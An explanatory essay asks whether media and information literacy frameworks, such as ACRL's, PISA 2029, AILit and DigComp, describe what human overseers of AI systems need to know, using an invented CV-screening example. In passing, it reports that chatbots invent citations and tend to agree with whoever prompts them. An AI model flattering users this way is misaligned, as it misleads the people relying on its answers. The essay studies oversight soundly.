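# Can media and information literacy define what people need to know to oversee AI systems?

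## What media and information literacy is, and what overseeing an AI system involves

Media and information literacy is the ability to find, analyse, evaluate, make and use messages and information. The term also names a field of research and teaching that began in libraries and in classrooms where teachers discussed newspapers, films and television. Librarians, teachers and international bodies, above all UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education and culture), have spent about fifty years working out what this ability consists of. Since around 2020 educators have applied much of the same vocabulary to artificial intelligence under the name "AI literacy".

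An overseer of an AI system is someone an organisation assigns to monitor the system and to correct, override or stop it. Radiologists do this when software marks up their scans, as do recruiters when software ranks their applicants. It is an open question whether "literacy", in the sense that librarians and media teachers gave the word, describes what an overseer needs to know. Someone who is good at judging newspapers may be poor at judging a machine that sorts job applications, or the two skills may share a core that schools can teach.

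### Two traditions and their merger

The phrase "information literacy" dates from 1974, when Paul Zurkowski used it in a proposal to the US National Commission on Libraries and Information Science. Zurkowski was president of the Information Industry Association, a trade body for American information firms, and he had workers in mind. *A Conceptual Analysis and Historical Overview of Information Literacy*, by Behrens, quotes his definition of information literates as people "trained in the application of information resources to their work" who had learned to use information tools to solve problems.

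Within two years other writers had given the phrase different meanings. Lee Burchinal tied it to efficient decision-making. Major Owens, a librarian who later sat in the US Congress, argued that voters with good information make more intelligent choices. Cees Hamelink, a communication researcher, wanted the public to escape the "pre-digested explanations" of large media institutions. So by 1976 information literacy could mean using information tools to do a job or resisting the organisations that supply the information. Librarians mostly developed the job skills, and Leaning (2019) notes in *An Approach to Digital Literacy* that few people followed Hamelink. In the 1980s American librarians made information literacy their teaching goal, which Behrens explains as a response to school-reform reports that had overlooked libraries. A broader definition, from the Auraria Library in Denver in 1985,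 covered accessing and evaluating information, as well as attitudes such as persistence and caution about accepting the printed word or a single source.

Media literacy has a separate history. Leaning describes three approaches that arose in turn and are all still used in classrooms. From the 1930s teachers tried to protect pupils from popular newspapers and films by training them to tell good culture from bad. From the 1960s many teachers wanted pupils to see how the media justify existing power relations, an approach Leaning calls demystification. From the early 1990s teachers increasingly had pupils make media themselves, on the theory that people learn by constructing things. Definitions also multiplied, and Leaning cites a count of more than twenty. An influential one appears in Patricia Aufderheide's 1993 report on a conference hosted the year before by the Aspen Institute, a US policy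 forum. It describes media-literate people as able to access, analyse, evaluate and produce messages in print and electronic media.

Leaning argues that each tradition lacked something the other had. Information literacy taught people to check whether information is valid, for instance by comparing several sources and asking whether a source suits the purpose. It never adopted the humanities' methods for asking whose interests a text serves. Media literacy had those methods, but scholars had developed them for broadcasting, and they worked poorly for digital technology.

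UNESCO combined media literacy and information literacy into one concept. In 2007, its General Conference asked the Director-General to explore new ways of supporting media and information literacy (Wilson, 2012). An expert group met in Paris in June 2008 to discuss a joint curriculum for training teachers, with UNESCO's *Teacher Training Curricula for Media and Information Literacy* (2008) as the background paper, and the curriculum appeared in 2011. Leaning found that the result was mainly a media literacy project with some information literacy added. In *Towards Media and Information Literacy Indicators*, prepared for a UNESCO meeting in Bangkok in November 2010, Moeller, Joseph and colleagues (2011) reduced the combined concept to three elements: access, evaluation or understanding, and use. They conceded that there was no universally accepted definition of media literacy, information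 literacy or even "media". UNESCO (2021) later said that a literate person should be able to engage critically with communications content, the institutions that facilitate it, and the use of digital technologies.

University librarians, meanwhile, revised their account of information literacy. The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), an American professional body, had used a set of competency standards since 2000. ACRL's *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015), formally adopted in January 2016, replaced them with six "threshold concepts", ideas that change how learners see a whole subject once they grasp them. One is that authority is constructed and contextual, which means that a source has authority for a particular community and purpose, and a reader has to ask which ones. Another is that how information was produced affects what it is good for.

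ACRL revised the Framework in September 2026, partly to cover generative AI. In an interview a few months earlier, Miller, Ross and Maye (*Perspectives on the Framework*, 2026) explained that the task force added AI to the existing concepts instead of creating a new one, because it judged that those concepts still gave librarians enough to work with. Learners should now understand, for example, that generative AI is not authoritative in itself and that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is prompting them. This is useful knowledge for anyone who reads AI output. A learner who has it knows that chatbots sometimes invent citations, but may not know how often a particular chatbot does so on a particular kind of question, which matters a good deal to an overseer.

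### Evaluation and practice, function and critique

The word "literacy" has two meanings in this literature. One is critical evaluation, in which a person uses what they know about evidence, sources and motives to judge whether to believe a message. For example, someone who sees a post about a local hospital closing might look for the hospital's own announcement before forwarding it. Literacy in this sense is a skill that a person has and can use on different messages.

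The other idea is literacy as a practice, meaning what people in a given setting do with texts and tools. They learn it from one another, and the setting's rules and power relations shape it. In an immigrant household, for example, a twelve-year-old may read out letters from the tax office while a parent decides how to answer them. It makes little sense to ask which of the two is literate, because they answer the letters together. The child's skill may be worth much less in a lawyer's office. Moeller and colleagues accept much of this. They call literacy situational and quote an earlier UNESCO text that traces the obstacles to literacy partly to "relations and patterns of communication structured by society". Leaning, however, objects that scholars who treat literacy purely as a social practice play down what is new about the technology.

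Stuart Selber, a scholar of writing and technology, also divided digital literacy by what the ability is for, into functional, critical and rhetorical kinds. Gu and Ericson (2025) summarise and build on his scheme in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*. Functional literacy is the ability to operate a medium or tool well enough for one's purposes. Critical literacy is the ability to ask who made a text or tool, for what purpose and in whose interest, and what it leaves out. Rhetorical literacy combines the two in making new digital media, and matters less for oversight. A traveller who can find the last train home on a journey-planning app has functional literacy with that app. Asking why the app lists one operator's tickets first, who pays for that position, and whether it omits a cheaper bus takes critical literacy.

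Neither skill guarantees the other. Many people use such an app expertly for years without wondering why it lists tickets in a particular order. Someone who can criticise the travel industry sharply may still struggle to use the app.

Gu and Ericson find much the same division in older writing about reading. In 1984 the psychologist Sylvia Scribner proposed that people think of literacy through three metaphors. Literacy as adaptation is the skill to handle the reading and writing that society requires. Literacy as power is the means for a community to organise and advance itself. Literacy as a state of grace is a virtue that marks its owner as a better or cleverer person. This third metaphor is easy to overlook, but people still use it. When an institution declares that everyone must become AI-literate, it is not always clear whether it wants people to learn to do something specific or to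 become better in some general way.

### How AI literacy grew from this vocabulary

Duri Long and Brian Magerko wrote the most widely cited definition of AI literacy in 2020. They called it "a set of competencies that enables individuals to critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They listed seventeen competencies. The term has since been used in school frameworks and the European Union's AI Act.

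Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy clearly borrows from earlier kinds of literacy. Using AI as a tool is a form of functional literacy, and any media teacher would recognise the phrase "critically evaluate". But a media-literate person evaluates messages and the institutions behind them, whereas Long and Magerko's AI-literate person evaluates technologies. The definition leaves open whether this means asking who profits from a system, learning in outline how it was trained, or measuring how often it fails. Each of these activities has different experts, and a person could be competent at any one of them and hopeless at the others.

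Later authors made different choices. Gu and Ericson reviewed 124 studies of AI literacy, most of them found by searching two databases for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to July 2024. They sorted each study by its conception of literacy (functional, critical, or indirectly beneficial, which corresponds to Scribner's state of grace) and of AI (as technical detail, as a tool, or as something with social and cultural effects). The studies varied widely in both respects. Some authors used "AI literacy" for lessons in which kindergarten children interact with social robots, and others used it for courses in which computer science undergraduates practise writing prompts. Gu and Ericson call it an umbrella term for very dissimilar but valid ideas, and they ask researchers to adopt more specific terms.

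Their selection rules covered schools and undergraduate teaching, and excluded adult retraining, professional training, and AI literacy for any discipline other than computer science. The disagreement they document is therefore about what pupils and students should learn. It gives no direct evidence about what a nurse or a recruiter needs, although an employer looking for "AI literacy training" will draw on the same ideas.

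Some researchers have begun to deal with this by splitting the concept. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (Hackl, Müller and Sailer, 2025) reports that recent work distinguishes generic AI literacy, for people who are not specialists, from domain-specific AI literacy, for professionals in fields such as medicine or engineering. Generic literacy includes recognising algorithmic bias and handling one's own data sensibly. Domain-specific literacy adds the technical and contextual knowledge that a profession requires. Oversight is closer to the domain-specific kind, but even that is broad, because it covers a whole profession, while an overseer works with one system, on one task, in one workplace.

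### What an overseer has to judge

A recruiter makes a convenient example, because the task is familiar and the mistakes are easy to picture. Suppose that a logistics company is hiring warehouse supervisors. A CV-screening system scores each application against the job description and marks it "recommend" or "reject". The recruiter oversees the system, can overrule it on any application, and can ask the company to stop using it. One vacancy draws 1,000 applications, of which the system recommends 100 and rejects 900. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 recommended applicants could do the job well, and that 45 of the 900 rejected applicants could too. (The numbers are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

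The recruiter may have to judge a single output, which means deciding whether the system was right about one applicant's place on the list. To do this, the recruiter reads the CV and compares it with what the job demands. This takes almost no knowledge of AI, but it does take knowledge of CVs and warehouses, which a good recruiter had before the software arrived.

Judging the system's reliability is harder. Reliability means how often, on which cases and how badly a system fails in the conditions where people use it, so nobody can judge it from a single case. In the example the system is right about 80 of the applicants it recommended and 855 of those it rejected, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 93.5 per cent. Yet 125 of the applicants could do the job, and the system rejected 45 of them, or 36 per cent. The failures may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that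 40 of the 125 suitable applicants had taken a career break of more than a year, and that the system rejected 30 of those 40 but only 15 of the other 85. The rejection rate would then be 75 per cent for suitable applicants with a career break and about 18 per cent for those without one. Each of the 30 rejections might look defensible on its own, so a reviewer could see the problem only by looking at many cases together.

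The recruiter could try to discover this by drawing 100 of the rejected applications at random and reading them without looking at the scores. On average, five would be suitable, perhaps three of them with career breaks, though chance alone could easily make the total two or eight. That is enough to raise a suspicion but not to settle it. Reading more applications wouldn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job. The company learns this only about the people it hires, so it has no record that would show the system's worst errors.

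Overseeing the system also involves judging how the company has arranged its use, which means who sees what, in which order, with how much time, and with what authority. At three minutes each, 1,000 applications take 50 hours to read, while the 100 recommended ones take five. A recruiter who has one day for the vacancy will read only the recommended pile, and so could be an excellent judge of CVs and still correct none of the 45 wrongful rejections. An overseer needs to notice this and ask whether the recruiter should read a CV before seeing its score, whether overruling the system takes more effort than agreeing with it, who looks at patterns across vacancies, and whether such a system should be used for this task at all.

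Each of these judgements plausibly resembles something in literacy teaching. Checking one output is like checking one claim. Someone who trusts a newspaper because its past stories have held up is making a rough judgement of reliability, and critical literacy has always included questions about the institutions behind a text. These similarities explain why the vocabulary of literacy was so easily applied to AI oversight, but they don't show that the skills transfer. For instance, people discuss newspapers' reputations in public, whereas the company's screening system may have no reputation outside the company.

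### Ways of getting reliance wrong

An overseer can err by accepting an AI output that is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting one that is right (under-reliance). If the recruiter accepts everything the system produces, they make 65 errors of over-reliance (20 unsuitable applicants on the list and 45 suitable ones off it) and none of under-reliance.

Being more suspicious can make someone a worse overseer. Suppose that the recruiter has been to a workshop on the dangers of AI and, with no better way of telling good recommendations from bad, throws out half of the recommended pile at random. On average, this removes 10 of the 20 unsuitable applicants and 40 of the 80 suitable ones, so errors rise from 65 to 95. The recruiter's suspicion was reasonable, since the system does make mistakes, but it made the outcome worse. The recruiter needed discernment, the ability to tell right outputs from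 wrong ones, rather than more or less trust in all of them. Any claim that a course makes people better overseers has to account for this difference, because a course can easily change how much people trust AI without changing how well they sort its outputs.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to stop checking it. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit automation, and distinguished two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the recruiter invites an unsuitable applicant because the score was high. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the recruiter overlooks one of the 45 suitable applicants in the rejected pile. Errors of omission are hard to notice for the person making them, because nothing happens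 at the time.

Over-reliance is an outcome in a particular case, and automation bias is one of its causes. A recruiter who reads a CV closely, considers it carefully and wrongly agrees with the system has over-relied on it, but not necessarily through automation bias, because the case may have been difficult. To establish bias, a researcher needs to know what the same person, or a similar one, would have decided without the system's advice. The remedy also depends on the cause. Knowing more about warehouses would help a recruiter with the difficult case, but one who has stopped reading the CVs needs something else, perhaps a different working day.

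### What it would mean to "define" an overseer's knowledge

"Define" can mean at least three things in the claim that media and information literacy can define what an overseer needs to know.

Defining what people need to know can mean listing the topics, skills and attitudes they should learn. People working on literacy have made such lists for decades, from Zurkowski's tools and techniques to ACRL's six concepts. For the recruiter, the list might include knowing that screening systems can learn bias from past hiring decisions. It is less obvious whether the list should also include this system's record on career breaks, since no general curriculum could contain that fact, although one might teach people to ask for it.

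Defining what people need to know can mean setting a level, or how much is enough. The media and information literacy tradition has been cautious about doing this. Moeller and colleagues place every kind of literacy on a continuum, on which hardly anyone is entirely literate or entirely illiterate. They expect the "sufficient" level to differ between communities and to shift as technology changes. For example, a person who is competent in a rural setting may be less so in a city, where the media environment demands more. This is a sensible view of citizens, but an employer deciding whether a recruiter may supervise a screening system needs a minimum level, which the continuum does not provide.

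It can also mean supplying a test of who is fit for the job. Experts in media and information literacy have found this difficult even for ordinary information. Moeller and colleagues reviewed the instruments available around 2010 and found that self-reports of behaviour gave inconsistent answers between individuals and communities, and that the paper tests never required anyone to locate or evaluate information. ACRL chose not to write its Framework as a set of learning outcomes and left libraries to design their own. In the 2026 interview, Sara Miller, who co-led the revision, said the threshold concepts are hard to assess because they are habits of mind that develop over time. The old standards were easier to measure, but Leslie Ross, the other co-leader, said a student can mimic a skill without understanding the concepts underneath it.

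The question is whether media and information literacy can define what the recruiter must know about single outputs, the system's reliability and the arrangement around it, how much of each is enough, and how to tell whether this recruiter knows it. The answer may differ for each part. Media and information literacy might cover much of what the recruiter needs to know, while employers would still have to decide how much is enough, and someone who can watch the recruiter at work would have to test for it.

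## The view that literacy frameworks can be extended to AI

Many librarians, media teachers and education officials believe that media and information literacy already covers most of what people need to know about AI. They reason that it teaches people to evaluate messages, and that a chatbot's answer, a generated photograph and a list of recommended videos are all messages. Schools and libraries have taught these skills for decades, so adding AI to their courses should be quicker and safer than inventing a new subject.

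In *The pattern beneath the practice*, Michael Rowe finds the same six dimensions in information, media, digital, data and AI literacy: recognising and accessing something, evaluating it critically, using it, creating with it, acting ethically, and judging when to do any of this. Students of information literacy question sources and students of AI literacy look for invented facts, and Rowe counts both as critical evaluation. He concludes that teachers of AI literacy can build on frameworks "tested across decades and domains". He also thinks literacy transfers, so someone who has learnt to judge library sources has part of the foundation for judging AI.

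Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, argue that media literacy and AI literacy are each incomplete without the other. AI systems now generate media content and select what people see, and people spend time with some of them, such as friendship chatbots. Media teachers who ignore AI will therefore miss much of how messages reach their pupils. AI lessons without media literacy tend to become technical and to neglect the stories and biases that AI systems spread. Ndungu, in *Integrating basic artificial intelligence literacy into media and information literacy programs*, argues that university librarians could add the basics of AI literacy quickly because they already teach students of every subject, whereas many universities teach AI literacy only in technical departments.

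The argument works well for chatbots, whose answers look like the texts that librarians and media teachers have always discussed. It is weaker for the recruiter's screening system. The system's output, "reject", is a message only in a limited sense, because nobody wrote it to persuade anyone and no second source reports on the same applicant. Rowe's six dimensions are also very broad. A building inspector and a wine critic, for example, both evaluate critically, but neither could do the other's job. The pattern he describes shows that courses can share headings, but not whether the skills under those headings carry over. Trials of media-literacy teaching can help to answer that question. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues note that media literacy has an established body of knowledge, while AI literacy is a relatively new field. The decades of testing therefore apply to the older courses, not to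 what educators are now adding to them.

### The PISA 2029 draft

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* is the first draft of a plan for a new part of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Each round of PISA tests something new alongside reading, mathematics and science, and in 2029 that will be "Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy". Two OECD officials wrote the draft with six academics, including Renee Hobbs, a media-literacy scholar at the University of Rhode Island, and Jon Roozenbeek, a Cambridge psychologist who studies how people resist misinformation.

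The group divides the subject into five competences. "Access and use" covers finding, querying and organising digital content, including with generative AI. "Analyse and evaluate" is the ability to "critically assess the purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of media content, whether a person or an AI system produced it. "Participate and collaborate" covers working with others online and behaving decently while doing so. "Create" means making media for a purpose. "Reflect and act ethically and responsibly" applies to everything else a student does, including small decisions such as whether to use a chatbot for homework.

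The group describes three draft levels for each competence. In "analyse and evaluate", a student at the low level checks who wrote something and whether the source is credible. An intermediate student also reads laterally (leaving a page to see what others say about its source) and notices when someone presents accurate information in a misleading way. A student at the high level seeks out varied sources, analyses the mechanisms and biases of AI tools, and allows for people's tendency to favour what they already believe.

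The most detailed example task is a role-play in which the student works for a newspaper. On a simulated desktop, a manager sends the student a link to a trending story, and the student has to find out whether the story is true before the paper decides whether to publish it. The student opens the page in a simulated browser, types search terms, and chooses among the results. The student then replies to the manager with a verdict (accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate), the address of at least one source, and the information that decided the verdict. In shorter tasks, students say which of several images are advertisements or AI-generated, and why, or in which situations they would use a chatbot.

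Much of the scoring is undecided. The group recommends giving a quarter of the testing time to "analyse and evaluate", a quarter to "create", and half to the other three competences combined. It wants to score students' steps as well as their final answers, which it says will need rules for evaluating sequences of behaviour. The draft has no such rules and no marking scheme, so it is unclear, for example, how a correct verdict backed by a poor source would score against a wrong verdict reached after a careful search. The OECD will revise the levels after a pilot study and a field trial.

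Even so, the newspaper task improves on the paper tests that Moeller and colleagues criticised, because students have to look for information and judge it. It can also detect excessive suspicion if it includes enough true stories, since a student who calls every story inaccurate will get those wrong.

The task differs from oversight because the student checks one story, knows that it needs checking, and can find the answer by searching. Overseers may see hundreds of correct outputs between two wrong ones, and nobody tells them which outputs are wrong. The group's list of eight things that should make tasks harder includes unfamiliar formats, vague instructions and a lack of hints, but not the rarity of errors.

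The draft gives less guidance on judging a whole system. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues suggest that people judge the credibility of media messages by features such as authority and authenticity, and the trustworthiness of AI systems by features such as transparency and explainability. Transparency and explainability help someone find out whether a system works, but they aren't evidence that it does. The recruiter's system could give a clear reason for every rejection ("fourteen months without employment") and still reject three quarters of the suitable applicants who had taken a career break.

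### AILit and DigComp 3.0

The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out a framework for primary and secondary schools, called AILit for short. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft, according to Hillary Rowe's announcement of the same title (2026). The consultation was wide, but it can't show whether the lessons work.

The framework has 19 competences in four domains. In "Engage with AI", pupils learn to recognise AI, check its outputs and think about its effects. "Create with AI" covers creative work, "Manage AI" covers dividing work between people and machines, and "Shape AI" covers examining and improving AI systems. Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each.

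One competence in the first domain is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected", which is almost exactly the choice an overseer makes about a single case. Beginners learn why outputs need checking, for example by comparing an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. Intermediate pupils plan a visitor's trip to their home town and check AI-generated restaurant tips against other sources, in case a restaurant has closed or never existed. Advanced pupils compare several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

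"Shape AI" goes beyond single outputs. Pupils read model cards, short documents that describe how a system works, its training data, its purpose and where it may fail. They also learn to evaluate AI systems with criteria and test cases. At the advanced level, they are expected to design their own criteria and compare a system's performance "across different inputs and users". A recruiter who compared an AI system's performance for applicants with and without career breaks would be doing a large part of the work of overseeing it.

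The suggested activities are more modest than the aim. Beginners discuss what would make a music recommender successful and compare its suggestions for users with different tastes. Intermediate pupils compare their classmates' strategies for a word puzzle with an algorithm's. Advanced pupils work in pairs, each inventing an AI tool and filling in a model card for the other's idea. None of these activities has pupils count the errors of a working system. The framework would allow a teacher to add this easily, for instance by having a class run an image classifier on 200 photographs and tally its mistakes by type of picture. But the OECD and the European Union expect pupils to reach this domain after the other three, and note that schools may need help from computer science teachers. The competence closest to judging reliability is therefore likely to be the last one pupils learn, if they learn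 it at all.

The official summary of AILit also shifts the emphasis of Long and Magerko's definition. They wanted people to evaluate AI technologies, but the OECD's abstract for *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* describes AI literacy as understanding how systems work and critically evaluating "their outputs". The competences in "Shape AI" are broader, but anyone who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that checking outputs is enough.

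China has also written a framework for schools. According to the Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026), the ministry published 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking at the end of November. An official explained schools had lacked clear goals for AI literacy and guidance on how to teach it.

DigComp is the European Commission's general description of digital competence, which governments and training providers use to design courses and tests. The fifth edition, *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), is for adults as well as children, and for work as well as school. It has five areas, 21 competences, four levels of proficiency and more than 500 learning outcomes, and it covers AI throughout rather than in a separate section. Including workers makes sense, because in 2024, 42 per cent of workers in 11 European countries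 reported a gap in their AI skills, and only 15 per cent had taken part in AI training.

The first area of DigComp covers searching for, evaluating and managing information. According to the wording reproduced in Ikanos' *European Digital Competence Framework DigComp 3.0*, a competent person can critically evaluate digital sources, content and the "processes used to generate them". The last phrase could include oversight, because a screening score is the product of a process, but it could equally describe an hour's lesson on how chatbots work. Cosgrove and Cachia call the framework non-prescriptive and a starting point, so someone else has to decide what evaluating a process involves for a particular job.

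### UNESCO and the librarians

UNESCO has extended media and information literacy partly by adding component literacies to it. Ndungu cites a workshop run by UNESCO's Myanmar office at which participants listed twelve of these, including news, cinema, archival and advertising literacy. Divina Frau-Meigs, a media scholar who has written for UNESCO on generative AI, proposes including algorithm literacy (knowing how algorithms work and what their use leads to). Ndungu agrees that it belongs in media and information literacy, but would put it under AI literacy, which she treats as another component. The concept may be too easy to extend. If it can include cinema and archives as well as algorithms, knowing that a skill falls within it does little to help an employer decide whether a job requires that skill.

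Ndungu reports that UNESCO's 2019 learning outcomes include comparing and evaluating content and checking whether the people who provide information are authentic and credible. UNESCO has a separate AI competency framework, which Hackl and colleagues summarise as covering understanding, evaluation, responsible use and creation.

Librarians have mostly worked from ACRL's six threshold concepts. In 2023 James and Filgo examined how ChatGPT relates to each of the six, although they acknowledged that their analysis was incomplete. Florida International University's libraries made a guide that contrasts generative AI with scholarly and crowdsourced information. Ndungu objects that these efforts address only the broad concepts and don't connect AI to the particular practices and attitudes that ACRL lists under each one, which a librarian needs to plan a lesson. She proposes additions to fill the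 gap.

Ndungu's treatment of searching shows how such an extension works and where it gets difficult. Students already learn that the wording of a query affects what a database returns, so they can easily learn that the wording of a prompt affects what a chatbot writes. But a database lists items by different authors, which librarians teach students to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, so students have to find something to compare it with. She wants students to judge that answer by factors such as its authority and possible bias. Authority is hard to assess when a text has no author, and even harder when the output is a score.

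Librarians also have to choose AI tools for their own libraries. This is closer to oversight than teaching students to check what an AI wrote, because librarians must judge how well the system works. The American Library Association's *AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers* notes that AI is entering library software, often without anyone consulting the staff. It asks library workers to decide whether to adopt a tool partly on ethical grounds and partly by "performance criteria".

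### How much of an overseer's job the frameworks cover

The table sorts the competences by whether they help someone to judge a single output, the system's reliability or the arrangement around it.

| Framework | A single output | The system's reliability | The arrangement around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA 2029 draft | Analyse and evaluate: trace claims to their sources, read laterally | Analyse and evaluate, mainly at the high level: analyse the mechanisms and biases of AI tools | Reflect and act ethically: decide whether to use AI, consider who has power over a system |
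| AILit | Engage 3: accept, revise or reject an output | Shape 1–3: investigate a system's limits, evaluate it against criteria, examine its data; Engage 6: explain how bias harms groups | Manage 1–4: decide whether to use AI, choose an approach, divide the work, monitor it |
| DigComp 3.0 | Area 1: evaluate sources and content | Area 1: evaluate the processes that generate content | Area 4: use technology responsibly |
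| Ndungu's additions to media and information literacy | Check generated content for authority and bias | Learn the general limits of AI, algorithms and data | Decide which tasks AI may do, and stay responsible for the result |

All four frameworks deal thoroughly with single outputs. This is the area where the older tradition is strongest and its methods need the least change.

The four frameworks also address reliability, but mostly through general knowledge about why AI systems fail, which gives the recruiter a reason to look for bias but no way to measure it. Only AILit lists testing a system as a skill to learn. Nine of its 19 competences appear in the table, and the other ten concern matters such as creativity, copyright and energy use.

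The arrangement gets more attention than one might expect, especially in "Manage AI". Pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the system. Advanced pupils set checkpoints in a group project, compare the AI tool's work with their goals, and change who does what if it doesn't meet them. Hackl and colleagues found something similar in the wider literature. Of 27 sources on AI literacy, 23 included critical thinking and 18 included skills for fitting AI into existing ways of working, but only two included knowledge of law and regulation.

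In these lessons, however, the pupils decide whether to use AI and can rearrange the work when it goes badly. The recruiter has a manager, a deadline and a process that somebody else designed. Changing that process may take legal knowledge, or at least the confidence to tell the manager that one day isn't long enough.

### What the recruiter would learn

Suppose the recruiter took a good course covering everything in the table. They would learn to check the system's "recommend" and "reject" outputs and to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with them. They would know that a system trained on past hiring decisions can repeat old prejudices. They would ask the vendor for a model card, and might well ask whether anyone had compared the system's errors for applicants with and without career breaks. That question alone could justify the course, because if the vendor had made the comparison,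 the answer would show how much worse the system does with applicants who have had career breaks.

If the vendor hadn't, the course would help less. Pupils can look up whether a restaurant has closed, but the recruiter can't look up which rejected applicants would have made good warehouse supervisors. Reading laterally might turn up useful customer reviews of the system or news of a lawsuit, but these would reveal little about how it treats this company's applicants. The recruiter would have to read a sample of the rejected applications and decide how many were enough. In one AILit activity that comes near this, pupils vote on a class pet, compare the result with surveys of their year and of the whole school, and see that a larger and more varied group can give a different answer. This is a good start, but it is far from teaching them how to decide how many applications to read.

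The course would also encourage the recruiter to set a checkpoint, such as reading 30 rejected applications before inviting anyone to interview. At three minutes each, this would take an hour and a half, which would barely fit into a day that already includes five hours on the recommended pile. On average, the recruiter would find one or two suitable people among the 30, which might lead to a good hire but is too few to reveal the pattern with career breaks.

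### The reply to the charge that these are school frameworks

Holding a school curriculum to this standard may seem unfair. In *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*, Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz argue for the PISA test on the ground that misinformation, personalised feeds and generative AI are changing public debate, education and culture. They are thinking of young citizens, not of people who supervise hiring software. But the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents AILit as complementing DigComp 3.0, the PISA test and the EU's AI Act, which does concern workplaces.

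People who favour extension can reply that the frameworks were meant only as a foundation. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, develops this idea in most detail. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, it has required measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, so organisations have to choose suitable measures and be able to justify them. Interface proposes three cumulative levels. Everyone in the organisation learns what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what can go wrong. People who need AI for their jobs also learn the limits of their particular tools and how to verify the outputs. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems also need "deep system-specific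 competence", which includes noticing when a system malfunctions or its performance drifts, detecting bias, and knowing when and how to override the system.

Interface places recruitment screening at the highest level, so the recruiter would need all three. On this view, DigComp and AILit don't need to mention career breaks, just as school biology doesn't need to train surgeons.

This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the original claim. Interface argues that general frameworks describe what workers should know about AI, and that this isn't enough. Although it suggests that DigComp and AILit can supply content at every level, it bases the oversight level on the AI Act's rules on human oversight and an international standard for managing AI systems. Most of what would distinguish a competent overseer from a well-informed colleague therefore comes from outside the literacy tradition, even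 if people still call it AI literacy.

Interface acknowledges that it found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. It recommends assessing overseers' competence at least once a year and whenever the system changes. But it advises against issuing certificates until researchers have validated a way of measuring AI literacy at work, because the available tests were built for students and the general public. For now, the logistics company would have to write its own lesson on the screening system and its own test of whether the recruiter had learnt it.

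## The view that literacy is a social practice and a form of critique

Some scholars of literacy would have expected the logistics company to end up writing its own lesson. They think it is wrong to describe literacy as a list of skills that a person learns in one place and can use anywhere. Some study literacy as a practice, others treat it as critique of the interests behind a text or tool, and many do both. They tend to distrust frameworks such as DigComp, which describe what a competent person can do but leave out where that person works and who has power over them.

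### Street's two models of literacy

The British anthropologist Brian Street studied reading and writing in Iranian villages and later contrasted two views of literacy. Street (2003), in *What's "new" in New Literacy Studies?*, calls one of them the "autonomous" model. People who hold it assume that literacy has effects by itself, so villagers who learn to read will think better, earn more and become better citizens, whatever conditions had kept them from reading before. Street preferred the "ideological" model, in which reading and writing always belong to some social practice, such as a particular school or job market, and their effects depend on that practice.

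Street applied the word "ideological" to every kind of literacy and did not mean it as an accusation. He objected to the autonomous model because it presents one group's way of reading as neutral and universal. He also thought teachers can't teach literacy as a neutral skill first and address its social effects later, because the way they treat their students already shapes what the students think literacy is.

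Street found "literacy" too loaded a word to use as a unit of study, so he studied "literacy events" and "literacy practices" instead. A literacy event is an occasion when a piece of writing matters to what people are doing together. Literacy practices are the wider habits and ideas that give such events their meaning. When the recruiter and a manager go through the system's list of recommended applicants, that is a literacy event. Whether the recruiter feels free to say that the list is wrong is part of the practice, and testing the recruiter alone would not reveal it. In a conversation with two colleagues, published as Street, Lea and Lillis, he summed up the anthropologist's advice to people who plan literacy programmes as "Hang on, look and listen".

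### Reading without school among the Vai

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested the autonomous model in the 1970s, before Street named it. Earlier researchers had found that schoolchildren in Senegal were better than unschooled children at sorting objects and explaining how they had done it, and had concluded that writing promotes abstract thought. But children learn many other things at school. To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, studied the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it outside school, without professional teachers.

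Scribner and Cole first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. People with more schooling did better at sorting and reasoning, but knowing the Vai script made no significant difference. They then tested how well people could analyse language, for example by asking them to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. People who could read the script had small advantages on some of these tasks and none on others.

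The researchers then changed their approach and watched how people used the script. Vai men recorded gifts at funerals, kept business ledgers and exchanged letters, and some wrote and received as many as forty letters a month. Because a letter has to make sense to someone who isn't there, Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much more informative explanations than those who couldn't, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They also tended to begin by saying what they were about to explain, as Vai letter-writers do.

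A listening test gave an even narrower result. The Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they recognise a word. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences split into either words or syllables. Readers of Vai had no advantage on the sentences split into words, but the advanced readers did far better than everyone else on those split into syllables.

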